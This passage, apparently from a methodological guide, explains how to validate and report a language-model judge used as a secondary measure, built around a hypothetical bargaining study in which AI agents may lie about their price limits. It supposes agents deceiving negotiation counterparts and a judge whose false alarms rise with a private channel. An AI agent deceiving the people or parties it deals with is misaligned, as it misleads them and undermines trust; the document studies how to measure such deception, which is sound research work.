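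Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, distinguish what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do. Researchers who use a judge must report the judge's exact version, settings and prompts, and the date of the study. They must also discuss its known biases and how well it agrees with experts. They should validate a sample of its judgments against human experts. The guidelines also rule out justifying a metric solely by citing its use in earlier work, as a paper would if it defended its deception judge only by citing Zheng and colleagues' work on chat answers.

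Two of their benchmarks for human validation fit rare behaviour poorly. They repeat the usual thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and is treated as reliable at 0.8 and unusable below 0.667. They also note that related fields commonly use 100 comparisons without further justification. If 10% of episodes are deceptive, a sample of 100 will include only about ten deceptive episodes. A judge that catches nine of them has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Alpha also shares kappa's problem with rare labels, so the full table of counts is more informative than either benchmark.

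Yang and colleagues offer a much shorter checklist of six questions, two of them about judges. The first is whether the researchers have validated the judge against human ratings. If a public benchmark covers the quality they want to measure, they can report the judge's correlation with the human ratings on it. Otherwise, they should label some of their own data for each quality. The second is whether human experts still rate the qualities that are sensitive or on which the judge agrees poorly with people.

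The checklist is practical, but it seems too lenient in allowing a public benchmark. As the precedents showed, a judge's agreement with human raters can change a great deal with the prompt, the material and the raters. A benchmark for summaries or chat answers cannot measure how often a judge mistakes an honest private message for a lie. Labelling some of a multi-agent study's own transcripts is safer.

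*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an intergovernmental network with ten members, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends deciding explicitly whether to automate the scoring, because automation can draw evaluators towards whatever is easy for a machine to score. Its scope excludes evaluations of agents and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A deception rate in a negotiation falls under both exclusions, so researchers can use the advice but can't claim that it was written for their case.

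### Full documentation or proportionate effort

Baltes and colleagues cite two studies in support of full documentation. A study of 85 software-engineering papers found 18 that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of these had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. Another study found at least one problem specific to language models in every one of 72 papers on security and software engineering, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of those problems.

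Researchers also can't always tell in advance which detail will matter. In Beesetty's study of failure labels, giving the judge the human reviewers' instructions removed most of its disagreement with the reviewers. A reader who had only the category's name could not have found the cause of that disagreement. The prompt already exists as a file, so publishing it takes almost no effort.

*Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) recommends that papers report in more depth when the language model is central to their claims, and that reviewers not demand extensive tests those claims don't need. It draws on interviews with researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) who build systems that contain language models. Many of them felt that reviewers now expected a technical evaluation whatever a paper claimed. One had to run a comparison costing about $20,000 to get a paper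 accepted.

Researchers who spend time refining a minor measure have less time for the main one. Ye and colleagues had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and described the same strategic personality to them in different formats. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, using a bulleted list instead of a paragraph lowered their cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. The same change shifted the rate by about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Cooperation in this game is a logged outcome, so even a perfect judge wouldn't have revealed this sensitivity to format. The bargaining researchers might learn more by rewording the agents' instructions and rerunning some episodes than by raising a secondary judge's kappa from 0.75 to 0.80.

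Ye and colleagues accept that no study can test everything, and ask researchers to report what they left untested. But their tests cover the simulation and leave measuring its results to a later stage, so researchers whose study passes these tests still need to check the judge.

The two positions disagree mostly about prompts. Baltes and colleagues want researchers to publish all of them, except for confidential material, while the HCI paper favours publishing those that are central to the claims or were difficult to develop. Baltes and colleagues have the better argument here, because a supplement has no page limit. The cost objection has more force against validation, but the two positions are closer on validation than they seem. Baltes and colleagues mostly use "must" for disclosures and "should" for choices of method, which researchers can depart from with a good reason. For minor uses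 of a model, they accept a brief statement of its role and don't expect a comparison with an open model.

A sensible rule is therefore to disclose every judge fully and scale the validation to the claim. At a minimum, if a paper compares judge scores between conditions, even in a supplementary table, people should have labelled some episodes from each condition. If the researchers can't do that, they can leave the comparison out.

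Baltes and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether the researchers made "reasonable efforts" rather than reject a paper for missing an impossible standard. A version number or prompt that is also missing from the appendix usually calls for a minor revision. They consider a formulaic limitations section more serious than any single omission and think it may justify a major revision. For a secondary measure, a reviewer could let the researchers choose whether to validate the scores, weaken the claim or remove it.

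### A minimum report

The following details are enough for a reader to assess a secondary measure. Most of them can go in a supplement, but the definition, the human check and the effect on the conclusions belong in the paper itself.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model and version, temperature and reasoning settings |
| Date | When the judge scored the transcripts |
| Prompt | The full text, including the rubric, scale and any examples |
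| Input | Which messages, instructions and outcomes the judge saw, and what the researchers hid |
| Relation to the agents | Same model, same family or another developer |
| Repeats | Runs per transcript, how the researchers combined them, how often they differed, and how many verdicts were missing |
| Human check | Who labelled how many cases, how the researchers chose them, and how far people agreed with one another and with the judge in each condition |
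| Known biases | Which biases the researchers tested, and which untested ones could affect this comparison |
| Effect on conclusions | Which claims would change if the scores were wrong |

The date matters because a company can change a commercial model without renaming it. Chehbouni and colleagues note that some papers identify their judge only as "ChatGPT", which could mean many models. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same output later, so researchers should also save every raw verdict.

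The report should also describe earlier versions of the prompt. NAAIMES recommends recording what changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. Suppose the bargaining researchers test five prompts on the same 100 labelled episodes and report the highest kappa. That figure will probably be too high, because the best-scoring prompt may have done well on those episodes partly by luck. They should choose the prompt using one set of episodes and report its agreement with the labels on a different set.

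Yang and colleagues followed this advice well in their own survey, which used models for measurement. They checked the models separately on each task. The models were fairly good at detecting whether a paper had compared its judge with people, agreeing with human annotators on 88.9% of 90 papers. But the models found an average of only 4.31 individual results per paper, while people found 13.86, mainly because the software had lost many tables when converting the papers to text. Yang and colleagues therefore used the models' answers for the first task and human annotations for the second.

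### Wording the claims

A secondary measure usually gets only a few sentences, and a small change in wording can overstate the result. The examples below assume that people have labelled 100 episodes from each half of the bargaining study and that the judge's error rates are the same as before.

| Purpose | Weak wording | Sound wording |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a precedent | "Language models agree with human judgment (Zheng et al., 2023), so we used one to measure deception." | "Zheng et al. (2023) found that GPT-4 often agreed with people about which chat answer was better. They did not test deception, so we compared our judge with human labels on 200 of our own episodes." |
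| Naming the measure | "Deception doubled, from 18% to 36%." | "Judge-rated deception rose from 18% to 36% of episodes." |
| Reporting agreement | "The judge was highly reliable (90% agreement)." | "Without the channel, the judge caught 9 of 10 deceptive episodes and wrongly flagged 9 of 90 honest ones." |
| Stating a limit | "Model judges may be biased." | "The judge wrongly flagged three times as many honest episodes with the channel as without it, so we do not use its scores to compare the two halves." |

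The name "judge-rated deception" should appear wherever the number does, including the abstract, the figures and the column headings, because readers often look at these without reading the methods, though using the name doesn't make a poor measure valid. The human result should come directly after the sentence about doubling, because many readers who saw that sentence alone would still conclude that agents lied more.

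The weak limitation in the last row applies to nearly any study, so it doesn't help readers assess this one. Baltes and colleagues criticise lists of general problems that don't explain how each one applies to the study's design. One sentence about the private channel and false alarms is more useful than a paragraph listing every known bias.

### A sample report for the bargaining study

Suppose the researchers decide to write a paper about earnings, and the log shows that sellers gain more with the private channel. Their methods section could describe the deception scores as follows, with "Model J" in place of the judge's real name.

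> The log records our main outcome, each agent's gain. As supporting evidence, we report judge-rated deception. Model J, version 3.1, read all 400 transcripts on 9 and 10 November 2026. It labelled an episode deceptive if either agent made a claim about its own price limit, costs or alternatives that its instructions show to be false. Model J and the agents' model come from different developers. The judge saw every message and both agents' instructions, but we replaced the agents' names with "Agent 1" and "Agent 2" and removed the label "private". We ran it three times on each transcript at temperature zero and used the majority label. All three labels matched for 380 transcripts, and no labels were missing. The supplement contains the prompt, its earlier versions and every output. Two people who had not seen the judge's labels independently labelled 100 episodes with the private channel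 and 100 without it. Each set contained five episodes chosen at random from each of 20 scenarios. Their kappa was 0.80 before discussion, and they found 10 deceptive episodes in each set. The judge flagged nine of the ten in each set, but it also flagged 9 of 90 honest episodes without the private channel and 27 of 90 with it (kappa with the human labels 0.59 and 0.28). We did not use these episodes to develop the prompt.

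The limitations section would then explain how these errors affect the paper's claims.

> The judge labelled 18% of episodes deceptive without the private channel and 36% with it, but our annotators found a rate of 10% in both halves. The judge also made more false alarms when the channel was present, so we do not treat its figures as evidence that the channel increases deception. The difference between the annotators' two rates was 0 points (95% interval −11 to 11), so we cannot rule out a moderate change in either direction. The sample contains too few deceptive episodes to estimate closely how many lies the judge misses. Our definition also excludes agents that conceal their limits by saying nothing. Deception may contribute to the sellers' higher gains, but these data do not show that it does. We calculated gains from the log for all 400 episodes and did not use the judge to select episodes,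 prompts or examples, so its errors cannot change the measured gains.

The interval accounts for the similarity between episodes from the same scenario. If the correlation within a scenario is 0.2, as in the earlier calculation, five labelled episodes per scenario give a design effect of 1.8. This widens the margin of error from about 8 points to 11.

The scores turned out to be useless as supporting evidence, but the researchers report them anyway. If they left the scores out after seeing the human labels, readers wouldn't learn that this judge raises more false alarms when agents have a private channel, and another team might use the same method and publish the 18-point increase.

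A measure used only for description needs far less space. If the researchers only wanted to show what agents discussed in private, they could write: "Model J, version 3.1, sorted the private messages by topic on 11 November 2026 (prompt in the supplement). One of us read 50 randomly chosen messages and agreed with 46 of the labels. We use the topics only to describe the messages."
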